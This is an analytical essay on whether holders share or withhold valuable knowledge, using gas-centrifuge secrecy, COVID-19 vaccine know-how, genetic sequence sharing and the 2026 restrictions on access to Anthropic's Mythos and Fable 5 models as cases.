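*The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) traces the American effort to control gas centrifuges to 1954, when Brazil asked to buy three small ones from a firm in occupied West Germany. The machines would have taken many years to produce enough uranium for a bomb, but the State Department objected and the occupation authorities refused the sale. Brazil got them a few years later, once West Germany could decide for itself.

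By 1960 a better centrifuge had made the problem more urgent. Gernot Zippe had helped develop it as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, and after his release he reproduced it at the University of Virginia. Union Carbide estimated for the Atomic Energy Commission that a country like Sweden could be enriching uranium for weapons in about five years, one like Brazil in six and a half, and one like Egypt in eight with outside help. A centrifuge plant would also be much easier to hide than one using the older method, gaseous diffusion, because a small centrifuge plant would use about four megawatts of electricity and gaseous diffusion took hundreds or thousands.

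The commission believed that West Germany had the most extensive centrifuge programme in the world, and German universities and companies worked on it openly. The Dutch were more discreet about theirs, but their government had no system yet for classifying it. In July 1960 an American delegation asked the two governments to classify all new developments. The Germans worried that secret research would look like a forbidden weapons programme, and they couldn't legally classify their work if the British or Dutch left theirs open. A State Department official, Arthur Hartman, had also warned that German companies would suspect the United States of protecting its monopoly on reactor fuel. Both governments still agreed, West Germany that autumn and the Netherlands early in 1961. Kistemaker, who had been proud of breaking American secrecy, now led the Dutch centrifuge programme and advised the delegation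 on what was still worth keeping secret.

The Soviet Union already had this centrifuge, so secrecy could not protect an American lead over it. A senator asked how secret it could be if the Russians knew it. John McCone, the commission's chairman, told Congress that the Soviets weren't the worry and named Japan, Israel, Egypt and Argentina instead. Marshall (1959) had written the previous December, in *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge*, that the commission wanted secrecy because it feared helping an "unfriendly nation" to make weapons material.

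The secrecy around centrifuges seems much more driven by fear of misuse than the reactor decisions were. In the 1960s, the commission asked four American companies to stop their private centrifuge research, after giving them permits for it. By the end of 1966, it had cleared at most about 600 people to see centrifuge secrets, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion.

Commercial advantage may still have played some part. McCone suggested that the United States could discourage newcomers in the long run by flooding the market with cheap reactor fuel, which would also have suited American suppliers.

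McCone expected secrecy to work only "for a while", and the secrecy lasted about 15 years. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, stole centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan. Pakistan also needed a secret purchasing network to get the equipment, and it later passed the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### A promise of the fullest possible exchange

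In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. In Article IV, all parties agreed to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under its voluntary guidelines, published in 1978, members should show restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. Since 2011, the guidelines have also listed conditions a buyer should meet, including belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and complying with its inspections. The members wrote the guidelines without the agreement of most of the countries affected.

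Many developing countries have complained that these limits break the promise in Article IV. The suppliers reply that the same article ties peaceful use to the treaty's ban on spreading weapons, and that an exchange that helps someone build a bomb is not a "possible" one. The wording supports either reading, and the treaty names no court to settle the dispute, so in practice the suppliers decide. Truman had the same freedom in 1946, when he told Attlee that "full and effective cooperation" didn't include designs for a plutonium plant.

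The pledge did bring research reactors, training, power stations and medical isotopes to countries that accepted inspections. Suppliers were strict about the small part of nuclear technology that leads most directly to a bomb. If holders of AI took the same approach, they might answer nearly all of a health ministry's questions but very few of a defence ministry's.

### Running a machine without knowing how to make it

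Black-box supply lets customers enrich uranium without learning how to build centrifuges. The manufacturer installs sealed machines and keeps the designs and manufacturing methods, while the customer runs the plant. The suppliers' guidelines now recommend terms of this kind. Urenco, a company that grew out of the British, Dutch and German programmes, enriches uranium in New Mexico on this basis. American staff operate the plant, but the knowledge of how to make the machines stays with the manufacturer in Europe.

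Brazil's three centrifuges had been black boxes, machines it could use but not copy, though no one had planned it that way. In 1960 Charles Marshall, the commission's director of classification, assured Congress that the Brazilians didn't know how to make them. Senator Albert Gore asked whether Brazil really couldn't reproduce something it had bought, and Marshall said it couldn't, because the machines were hard to make.

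Hosted access to an AI model follows the same principle, since the customer gets the output without the means of producing it. However, if relations break down, the owner of a hosted model can cut off the customer immediately. A centrifuge supplier can refuse spare parts and repairs, but the machines already on the customer's land may keep running for years.

A centrifuge supplier also has less control over how its product is used than a company that hosts an AI model. George Kolstad of the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that a centrifuge cascade built for reactor fuel could be converted to make uranium for weapons by "changing the plumbing". Suppliers rely on international inspectors to detect such a change. The company hosting a model can screen each request before answering it, although its filters make mistakes.

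A government with its own enrichment plant has some protection against being cut off, and it doesn't have to tell the manufacturer what it is doing from day to day. A government that uses a hosted model has no such protection, and its questions may reveal to the provider what it is worried about. A closer AI equivalent of black-box supply would be a sealed computer in the recipient's own data centre that ran the model but didn't let anyone copy the weights, which would make a pledge harder to withdraw.

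Buyers of black-box equipment can also eventually develop the technology themselves. Brazil announced in 1987 that it had enriched uranium with its own centrifuges. China, which bought Russian centrifuge plants in the 1990s, now makes its own centrifuges.

### Who helped whom

Some states did share the most sensitive nuclear technology. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig collected the known cases in *Exporting the Bomb* (2009) to find out why. He counts three kinds of help as sensitive: helping to design or build a weapon, supplying significant quantities of weapons-grade material, and helping to build enrichment or reprocessing plants. He doesn't count research reactors, power stations or scientific exchanges. He included a case only if at least two sources confirmed it.

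The list in the companion study, Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009), has 12 recipients. The table rearranges it by supplier.

| Supplier | Recipients | Recipients known to have received a weapon design |
|---|---|---|
| France | Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Egypt | Israel |
| China | Pakistan, Iran, Algeria | Pakistan |
| Pakistan | Iran, Libya, North Korea | Libya |
| Soviet Union | China | None |
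| Italy | Iraq | None |
| West Germany | Brazil | None |

Kroenig then compared possible suppliers with possible recipients between 1951 and 2000 to see what made help more likely. Three strategic conditions mattered, while economic motives made little difference. States were less likely to help a country they were strong enough to invade, more likely to help one that shared an enemy with them, and less likely to help anyone if they depended on a superpower for protection. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were also less likely to supply help, according to Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008).

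In a 2010 talk, also called *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig explained the pattern by who loses when another country gets the bomb. A state that could invade that country, or threaten to, loses that option. A state too weak to invade never had it, and may be glad that the bomb constrains a stronger rival.

France and Israel are the clearest example. Egypt was Israel's enemy and was supporting the rebellion against French rule in Algeria. France was in no position to invade Israel, so it lost little by building a plutonium plant there and handing over a weapon design.

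The Soviet Union's help to China is harder to explain, because the Soviet army could have invaded China. The two countries did share an enemy, and Moscow wanted China to be able to deter an American attack. In 1957 it also promised China a sample bomb and the information needed to make one. It broke this promise in June 1959, as relations worsened, and withdrew its advisers the following year. The Soviet Union would still have had the information after sharing it, so a shortage doesn't explain why it withheld the information.

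Dependence on a superpower matters because a holder may be willing to share and still give way to a stronger one. British officials saw this coming in the late 1950s, when Norway arranged to send Israel 20 tons of heavy water from Britain. One diplomat preferred not to tell the Americans, according to Kleemans, in case they asked Britain to insist on stricter conditions. (Heavy water falls outside Kroenig's definition of sensitive help.)

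Kroenig also found that, after allowing for wealth, industry and rivalries, a state that received help was about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons in a given year as one that didn't. Suppliers may have picked countries that would have succeeded anyway. To try to correct for this, Kroenig compared recipients with similar countries that got no help, and the estimated effect grew. But only three of the recipients, China, Israel and Pakistan, had acquired weapons by 2000, so the exact multiple is unreliable.

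In a review of Kroenig's later book on the subject, Wellerstein (2012) found that the theory explained France and Israel very well and Pakistan much less well. Kroenig treats each state as a single actor with one strategy, but it is unclear how far Pakistan's government directed Khan's deals, and a sum too small to matter to a state can be very tempting to an individual. Wellerstein also points out that wartime American help to Britain doesn't count under Kroenig's definition, although the Americans largely accepted that it would lead to a British bomb.

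The study also mixes knowledge with goods, which is a bigger problem for the question of free copying. Most of the cases involve plants or equipment, which are expensive to supply. A weapon design is the kind of help most like an AI answer. Kroenig could confirm only three recipients of weapon designs, although he notes widespread suspicion that Pakistan also gave them to Iran and North Korea.

Even so, suppliers chose recipients for strategic reasons rather than by what the help cost, which counts against the hopeful argument that advice will be shared because it is free to copy. But some holders shared even the most dangerous technology when the recipient's strength would mainly threaten others, which counts against the argument that holders always keep such technology to themselves. A company or state in second place in AI might similarly share more freely than the leader.

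### Is nuclear knowledge a fair comparison?

Nuclear secrecy kept bombs from people who might have used them, so it doesn't prove that those with knowledge withhold it merely to stay ahead. The centrifuge case supports this objection, because the Americans kept the technology secret even after their main rival had it. The reactor and calutron releases are better evidence for withholding knowledge to stay ahead, because officials openly weighed them against the American lead over Russia.

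Kroenig's explanation makes the two motives harder to separate. If Egypt had built a bomb in the 1960s, millions of people would have been in more danger, and the United States would have lost some of its power to intervene in the Middle East. In the decision rule, the same event adds to both d, the expected harm from misuse, and p, the lost advantage. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence about knowledge that is both dangerous and strategically valuable. It is much weaker evidence about an answer that couldn't hurt anyone but would lose the holder an advantage if shared.

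Another objection is that bomb designs were of little use without uranium-235 or plutonium. General Groves told the Senate in 1945 that getting this material had been the hardest part of the project. In 1946, the US government's Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed to prevent nuclear war by giving a UN agency physical control of the world's uranium, rather than by relying on secrecy. On this view, a physical shortage slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, much as one held back COVAX.

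By the late 1950s, enriched uranium was scarce but uranium ore no longer was. Countries with ore lacked enriched uranium partly because they didn't know how to build an enrichment plant. The Americans were keeping back that knowledge, which would have ended the shortage.

The objection is still partly right, because a country that knows how to build a plant may not be able to afford one. In Kroenig's figures, enough heavy industry raised a country's chance of getting the bomb about thirtyfold, far more than foreign help did. Some AI advice has the same limit, since a vaccine design is little use to a country with no factory. Other advice needs only a few computers to act on, such as how to exploit a flaw in a rival government's software.

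The strongest objection to the comparison is that nuclear know-how was never free to copy. Much of it was tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't fully get from written instructions. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued, partly from interviews with American weapon designers, that designing bombs depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that the skill could die out if nobody practised it. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was working. Iraq spent a decade trying one enrichment method after another and never built a bomb.

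If tacit knowledge was this important, c, the cost of supply, was well above zero, and some of what looks like refusal may have been reluctance to lend experts. That reluctance can't have been the whole reason, because the Americans also classified drawings and measurements, which would have cost almost nothing to send. They seem to have thought that these documents would save a recipient years of work even if they didn't teach everything.

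The physicist R. Scott Kemp argues that many countries could have built a simple Soviet-type centrifuge without much foreign help. Burr notes that Kemp also thinks Iran's programme might have gone better if it had started with that design instead of the ones it got from Pakistan. In 1960, the British similarly warned that someone might build inefficient but usable centrifuges from published research. Kistemaker replied that the Germans had published plenty of theory but not the practical know-how, and that withholding the know-how might be enough to keep the technology under control.

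An AI advisor could weaken that kind of control. If an engineer's centrifuge keeps breaking from vibration, an advisor can ask what the vibration sounds like, suggest a cause and look at a video of the next attempt, which a drawing can't do. It probably can't replace an experienced technician in the room. But the more practical skill it can pass on, the more a poor country's engineers gain from access to it, and the more reason its holder has to fear that other engineers would misuse it.

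## Were vaccine recipes and genetic sequences shared more freely than doses and samples?

A vaccine recipe is valuable and can do very little harm, so a company that keeps one secret probably isn't worried about misuse. Vaccines therefore test whether holders share what they can copy more cleanly than bombs do. The same companies also controlled doses, which they couldn't copy, so we can compare how they treated the two. Plants, animals and viruses allow a similar comparison, because a laboratory can often work with either a physical sample or the genetic sequence read from it.

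Genetic sequences spread much more freely than samples, but vaccine recipes did not spread more freely than doses. Pfizer and Moderna supplied vaccines to poorer countries while refusing to teach manufacturers there how to make them.

### Who joined the technology pool

In May 2020 WHO and the government of Costa Rica launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP). Anyone with a vaccine, test or treatment could choose to license it through the pool to manufacturers elsewhere, along with the data and know-how for making it.

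*WHO Secures First COVID-19 Vaccine Licence from Private Pharmaceutical Company* (Anderson, 2023) reports that the pool had five licensing agreements by the end of August 2023. The largest came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Medicines Patent Pool (2022), the UN-backed body that manages the licences, announced that this agreement offered 11 technologies, including the stabilised spike protein found in existing vaccines. Spain's national research council contributed an antibody test and a prototype vaccine, and the University of Chile contributed another antibody test.

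Medigen, a small Taiwanese vaccine maker, was the only company to have contributed by then. It signed in July 2023, two months after WHO declared the emergency over. SD Biosensor, a South Korean company, added its rapid-test technology in January 2024, according to the Medicines Patent Pool (2024).

Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna stayed out, citing the cost and risk of developing vaccines. This first-copy argument is weaker than usual for Moderna because the US government paid for much of its vaccine's development. The main difference between those who joined and those who didn't is how much revenue they stood to lose. Moderna sold about $17.7 billion of its vaccine in 2021, whereas a public research institute does not depend on vaccine sales.

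### Moderna gives up its patents

A patent publicly describes an invention and lets its owner sue anyone who uses the invention without permission. It usually leaves out much of what a manufacturer needs to know, such as mixing conditions and working procedures.

On 8 October 2020, Moderna (2020) promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents against other vaccine makers "while the pandemic continues". The company's president, Stephen Hoge, told BNN Bloomberg (2020) that investors had started to notice that Moderna's patents might apply to other companies' vaccines. The same day, Doctors Without Borders (2020) objected that patents were not enough without know-how.

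A year later Moderna's chairman, Noubar Afeyan, told the Associated Press that the company would not share its vaccine recipe. He repeated the patent pledge but found it hard to imagine newcomers quickly reaching "any meaningful scale" (D'emilio, 2021, *Moderna has no plans to share its COVID-19 vaccine recipe*). If he was right, the pledge gave other manufacturers little they could use in the short term.

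The pledge was also easier to take back than know-how would have been, because Moderna could still go to court over its patents but could not have made trained engineers forget how to make the vaccine. In March 2022 it replaced the pledge with a permanent promise that covered only vaccine for use in 92 lower-income economies (Moderna, 2022). South Africa isn't one of them, so on the new pledge's wording a South African factory could make the vaccine for Malawi but not for South Africans. That August Moderna sued Pfizer and BioNTech, seeking damages from the day after the change. An essay from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2022) argued that the original pledge had been legally binding for as long as the pandemic lasted.

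Moderna was more generous with doses than with know-how. It agreed to supply COVAX with up to 650 million doses at its lowest price, and by March 2022 about a quarter of the 825 million doses it had made had gone to low- and middle-income countries. A discounted dose can be used only once, while a manufacturer that has learned the technique can compete for years, including in vaccines for other diseases. In the decision rule, p was far larger for the know-how than for the doses.

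### Starting from a published sequence

In June 2021 WHO chose Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, as the hub of a programme to spread mRNA vaccine production to poorer countries. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that lead the body's cells to make a piece of the virus, which trains the immune system. The plan was to get the technology from an established manufacturer, but Afrigen's head, Petro Terblanche, said the companies "didn't even want to talk." Herder and Benavides (2024), in *'Our project, your problem?'*, interviewed Terblanche and 34 other people involved in the programme or working in related fields.

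Scientists at Stanford had already published the genetic sequence of Moderna's vaccine. Afrigen started from that sequence rather than Pfizer's because of Moderna's patent pledge. The University of the Witwatersrand designed the DNA template, and a Canadian firm sold Afrigen a machine for wrapping the mRNA in tiny balls of fat. Developing the vaccine in the laboratory took two months, according to *Despite Moderna Withholding Tech Transfer, Afrigen Makes mRNA COVID Vaccine* (Cullinan, 2022).

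But Afrigen had made only a small quantity, and it didn't know the proportions Moderna used. Martin Friede, who coordinated the hub for WHO, estimated that with help from a company that had an approved vaccine, the South Africans could have got their own vaccine approved in 12 to 18 months. Without help, he expected it to take at least three years. By his estimates, the refusal delayed approval by at least 18 months. Friede was trying to persuade companies to help at the time, so he had a reason to make the difference sound large.

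Even the three-year estimate was too short. *'Failure was Never an Option'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Afrigen received certification to make material for early clinical trials in May 2026, nearly five years after its selection. Moderna's refusal explains only part of that time. Afrigen did get some expert help from NIH researchers, who began sharing their knowledge and training its scientists in 2022. Demand for COVID-19 vaccines also fell, and the hub turned to diseases such as tuberculosis, for which there was no successful mRNA vaccine to copy. *WHO's mRNA Vaccine Hub Faces 'Uncertainty and Structural Weaknesses'* (Health Policy Watch) adds that funders rejected several of Afrigen's proposals.

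### Were factories the real limit?

Afeyan argued that for the next six to nine months, the most reliable way to get good vaccines was for Moderna to make them. More generally, the companies argued that factories and skilled people were the bottleneck, so sharing the recipe would not have helped much.

Afrigen's experience partly supports this, because the company had a version of the recipe within months but no approved product five years later. An official at South Africa's medical research council thought the country's vaccine projects would need about 1,000 skilled people. The hub's organisers write in the Medicines Patent Pool's *mRNA Technology Transfer Programme* (2025) that technology transfer "cannot occur in a vacuum", and they aim for up to 11 certified factories by 2030.

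But skills were a large part of what the companies were withholding. Moderna could pass them on when it wanted to. In May 2020 it hired Lonza, a Swiss contract manufacturer, to help produce the vaccine, and Lonza's new lines in Switzerland were running by early 2021. Lonza had far more experience than Afrigen, but several of the hub's other partners had made licensed vaccines before. One was Bio-Manguinhos, a Brazilian state manufacturer. Its former head of vaccine innovation told Herder and Benavides that Moderna wouldn't speak to the manufacturer about COVID-19, and that Pfizer wanted it only to put finished vaccine into vials.

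AstraZeneca did transfer its technology to Bio-Manguinhos and to the Serum Institute of India, which was COVAX's main supplier until India banned exports. This shows that some factories outside the rich countries could use know-how when they got it. It doesn't prove that an mRNA transfer would have gone as well, because AstraZeneca's vaccine was of a different type.

Afeyan may still have been right about those nine months. Moderna had few experienced engineers in 2021, and sending any to Cape Town would have taken them off its own production lines, so c was not zero. But if that was why Moderna refused, the refusal should have ended once vaccine was plentiful. In March 2022 Moderna said that supply was "no longer a barrier" outside the 92 poorer economies, yet in August 2023 it was still outside the pool. It did offer to license its technology in the better-off countries on "commercially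 reasonable terms". This suggests that Moderna's main motive was commercial return, and that shortage was a real but temporary one.

Corbevax, a COVID-19 vaccine from Texas, is an example of sharing without a profit motive. Philanthropists paid for its development, and the researchers Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi offered it free of patents. India authorised it in December 2021 (Meyer, 2022, *Moderna wouldn't share its vaccine technology*).

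### What the WTO changed

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require members to protect patents and trade secrets. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend most of these protections for COVID-19 products. More than 100 countries supported the request, but a few wealthy ones delayed it, according to Amnesty International Canada.

The decision that WTO ministers adopted on 17 June 2022 was much narrower. Governments could already issue a compulsory licence, which lets a manufacturer make a patented product without the patent holder's consent, but most of the output had to stay in the home market. As Syed explains, the decision lifted that limit for COVID-19 vaccines, so a manufacturer could export every dose it made under such a licence. The change lasts five years and doesn't cover tests or treatments. Knowledge Ecology International's *The June 17, 2022 WTO Ministerial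 Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022) called it an exception to an export restriction, "not a waiver".

It came when manufacturers could already make more vaccine than countries were ordering. It also couldn't have given Afrigen the proportions Afrigen was missing. A government can override a patent within its borders, but it can't make engineers in Massachusetts share what they know. Even the original request would only have stopped companies from suing over trade secrets, and wouldn't have required them to teach anyone.

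### Genes without samples

Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty, states have sovereign rights over the plants, animals and microbes in their territory. A company that wants a sample of a rare plant may therefore need the government's permission, and the government can ask for a share of any profits.

Sequencing gets around this. A machine reads the order of the chemical letters in the plant's DNA, and a scientist uploads the result to a public database. A company on another continent can download the file, order a synthetic copy of one gene and put it into yeast, which produces the useful substance. The company never handles the plant, so it may have nobody to ask for permission. Negotiators call such files digital sequence information.

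On 11 January 2020 a team in Shanghai posted the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus online, and Moderna used it to settle the design of its vaccine two days later, without a sample of the virus. The Chinese authorities had not approved the posting and closed the team's laboratory the next day, but by then anyone could download the sequence.

The sharing of genetic sequences is the best evidence so far that AI advice would be shared more reliably if it could be copied for free. Because sequences could be copied for free, they were very easy to share and almost impossible to take back. It also helped that most of the people holding the files were scientists, who gain credit by publishing, rather than companies with something to sell or governments seeking something in return.

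The countries that supplied the samples benefited much less. In 2024 governments agreed to set up the Cali Fund, hoping to raise billions of dollars to protect nature. The fund asks companies that use sequence data to contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. By October 2026 it had collected $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The money came from three companies in the 20 months since the fund opened, according to EconoTimes' *Cali Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch* (2026). At the revenue rate, a single drug company with $50 billion in sales would be asked for about 7,000 times that total.

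Contributions are voluntary, and a company that pays gets the same data as one that doesn't. At the UN biodiversity conference in Yerevan that month, the COP17 Presidency was still asking ministers, in its *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, whether companies should pay on all their revenue or only on products that use the data. The president's draft decision, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the two rates as "indicative" and proposed a working group that would report to the next conference.

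Nothing was scarce here, so the companies' motive for not paying was commercial. For the countries, free copying removed c but also most of b, because they could no longer charge for access. Similarly, an AI company that publishes its model's weights can still ask for favours afterwards, but it can no longer withhold the model from those who refuse.

### Indonesia stops sending viruses

Since 1952 national laboratories had sent influenza viruses to a WHO network without charge, and the network passed suitable ones to vaccine makers. In early 2007 Indonesia, which had more deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, announced that it had stopped sending samples. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, complained that Indonesia gave its viruses away but would be unable to afford the vaccine,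 even if it could get any.

Indonesia opened its H5N1 sequences to scientists everywhere in August 2006, but months later it was withholding its virus samples to bargain. Vaccine makers still normally started from a real virus, so the samples gave Indonesia more bargaining power than the sequences did. Samples aren't scarce in the way vaccine doses are, because a laboratory can grow more, but a shortage of vaccine lay behind the dispute. Flu vaccine factories could supply only a fraction of the world's population, and rich countries had already reserved much of the output.

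Withholding samples was risky because the network used them to watch for mutations that might start a pandemic, and Indonesians could have been among the first victims. But it led WHO's members to adopt the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Under the framework, a vaccine maker that receives viruses from the network signs a contract and chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO or reserving 10% at an affordable price. Manufacturers that use the network also together pay about $28 million a year, which is half of the network's estimated running costs and roughly 4,000 times what the Cali Fund has collected in total.

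No flu pandemic has tested the promises of vaccine since then, and a government could still block exports, as India did in 2021. The contracts also cover only physical viruses, so a company that designs its vaccine from a published sequence doesn't have to sign one.

### The unfinished annex

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted on 20 May 2025, would extend the influenza bargain to other dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO and donate at least half of that share. The rules for sharing the pathogens and their sequences are to go in an annex, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is ready.

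Negotiators failed to finish the annex by May 2026, and WHO's members gave them another year. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September they were still discussing which pathogens it should cover. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that after another round of talks in November, governments again promised to finish by May 2027.

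Buder (2026) explains in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that the African countries and the European Union have each proposed a system with legally binding contracts. They disagree about where to keep the sequences, on what conditions to share them, and when a company's obligations begin. WHO may never learn which companies used a sequence if anyone can download it anonymously. Requiring companies to register and sign a contract first would let WHO hold them to its terms, but scientists may lose some of the speed they had in January 2020. Countries that want stricter terms are trying to slightly restrict access to sequences that can be copied freely, for the same reason that Indonesia kept its samples.

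Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that supplying pathogens gives countries reliable bargaining power, since companies can often get the same pathogen elsewhere. Love would attach the sharing obligations to the finished product instead. A government that has to approve a vaccine before it can be sold could require the maker to share some of it, whoever supplied the sequence. Governments of large, rich markets have the most power to do this, but they were the ones that bought up the early doses of COVID-19 vaccine.

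## Who was refused the strongest AI models in 2026, and on what grounds?

Several refusals between April and October 2026 kept some of the strongest AI models, at different times, from the general public, foreign companies, allied governments and Britain's official testers. In one of them, in June, the US government ordered an AI company to stop serving customers it wanted to serve. This was the reverse of the Moderna case, in which no government could make the company teach outsiders its recipe. The companies and officials who explained the refusals mostly cited the danger of cyberattacks. None mentioned the cost of copying, and computing capacity became an issue in only one of the disputes.

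### Fifty organisations get Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Mythos was better than all but the most skilled people at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warned that attackers might soon have similar tools, so defenders needed to start repairing their software at once. The company gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

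Restricted releases began before 2026. In 2019, OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages while it was worried about disinformation, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

Anthropic offered the organisations it chose up to $100 million in free usage of Mythos, enough for 800 billion tokens of output at the price it planned to charge later, so the cost of supplying the model doesn't explain the restriction.

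Google's place on the list is the best evidence about Anthropic's motive. Google's models compete with Claude, and a company protecting its lead would refuse even a careful competitor, while one that feared misuse would not. But this evidence is limited because Google also supplies Anthropic with computing power, which makes it awkward to turn away, and because a competitor learns much less from using a hosted model than from having the weights. OpenAI wasn't among the named partners, but Anthropic didn't name most of the others.

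Anthropic did mention advantage, but over other countries rather than other companies. Its announcement said that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Anthropic also accused the states it had in mind, such as China and Russia, of cyberattacks. Keeping Mythos from them would both protect the lead and prevent misuse, so we can't tell from the refusal which mattered more.

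### Was there enough computing power?

By the end of April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, and the White House objected. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials worried about misuse and that Anthropic couldn't serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported that the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, was already using Mythos.

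This was close to the problem COVAX faced, with a powerful customer trying to keep others from drawing on a limited supply. It is unclear how limited the supply was. Officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Gizmodo thought capacity probably mattered at least as much as safety in Anthropic's slow rollout. An Anthropic spokesperson denied this, telling Axios that "Compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

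By June the denial looked credible. On 2 June, after several weeks of talks with the government, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, twice the number the White House had objected to. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners. Both used the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. A company with too few chips to serve a few hundred organisations would be unlikely to have offered the same underlying model to everyone.

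Capacity may have mattered more in April. Mythos Preview was to cost two and a half times as much per token as Fable 5, which suggests that it took more computing to run, although prices are only a rough guide to costs. Even in July, Anthropic let most subscribers use no more than half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. Supply was probably still tight in July, but Anthropic was managing it with limits and prices instead of turning people away.

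The way Anthropic chose its 150 new partners also fits a fear of misuse. They came from more than 15 countries and had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that, as far as the company knew, no developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos's abilities.

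Oddly, Anthropic released Fable 5 seven days after writing this. It may have meant safeguards precise enough to allow useful security work while blocking attacks. Fable 5's filters were less precise and sent many harmless security questions to an older, weaker model. If so, Anthropic withheld the dangerous skill and sold the rest, which is consistent both with worry about misuse and with wanting to earn money from a model it had already paid to train.

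### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The government had received a report of a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no details.

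Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Hosted access lets the holder of a model refuse individual users, but only on grounds the holder can check. Anthropic could see its customers' accounts and questions, but not their passports. The American military had a similar problem before 2000, when it couldn't give hikers an accurate GPS signal without giving it to everybody.

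Anthropic's older models stayed available, and customers kept any answers they had already received. The company obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process for doing so.

### When a question from abroad became an export

Export controls normally cover goods, software and technical knowledge that leave a country, but they can also apply when somebody passes controlled knowledge to a foreigner inside the country. But a foreign customer of Anthropic receives only text on a screen. The model's weights stay on computers that Anthropic or its cloud suppliers control.

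The Commerce Department had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export, provided that the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Companies had relied on those opinions. The June directive treated remote use of a model as a release of controlled technology. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this novel. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, described the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

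Mayer Brown points to other oddities. The department seemed to be controlling the model itself, whereas an earlier rule, which the Trump administration had decided not to enforce, covered only the weights. The letter relied partly on a regulation meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but its ban also covered ordinary civilians elsewhere, such as a nurse in Canada. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

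Under the old interpretation, an American company could pledge hosted access to a foreign health ministry without asking anyone. If remote use counts as an export, as the new interpretation holds, the company can keep its pledge only as long as its government lets it, so either the company or the government can refuse the ministry access.

In early June, after weeks of negotiations, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, but the US government's directive ended the offer within days (Chatham House, 2026, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*). Anthropic was still willing to share the model. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

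### Was misuse the reason?

A ban on foreigners is a strange way to prevent misuse. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a hospital in Oslo and some of the engineers who built the model. The United States also made no exception for its allies, just as it had made none for Britain in 1946. These choices fit better with a wish to keep a powerful tool in American hands than with a wish to prevent misuse.

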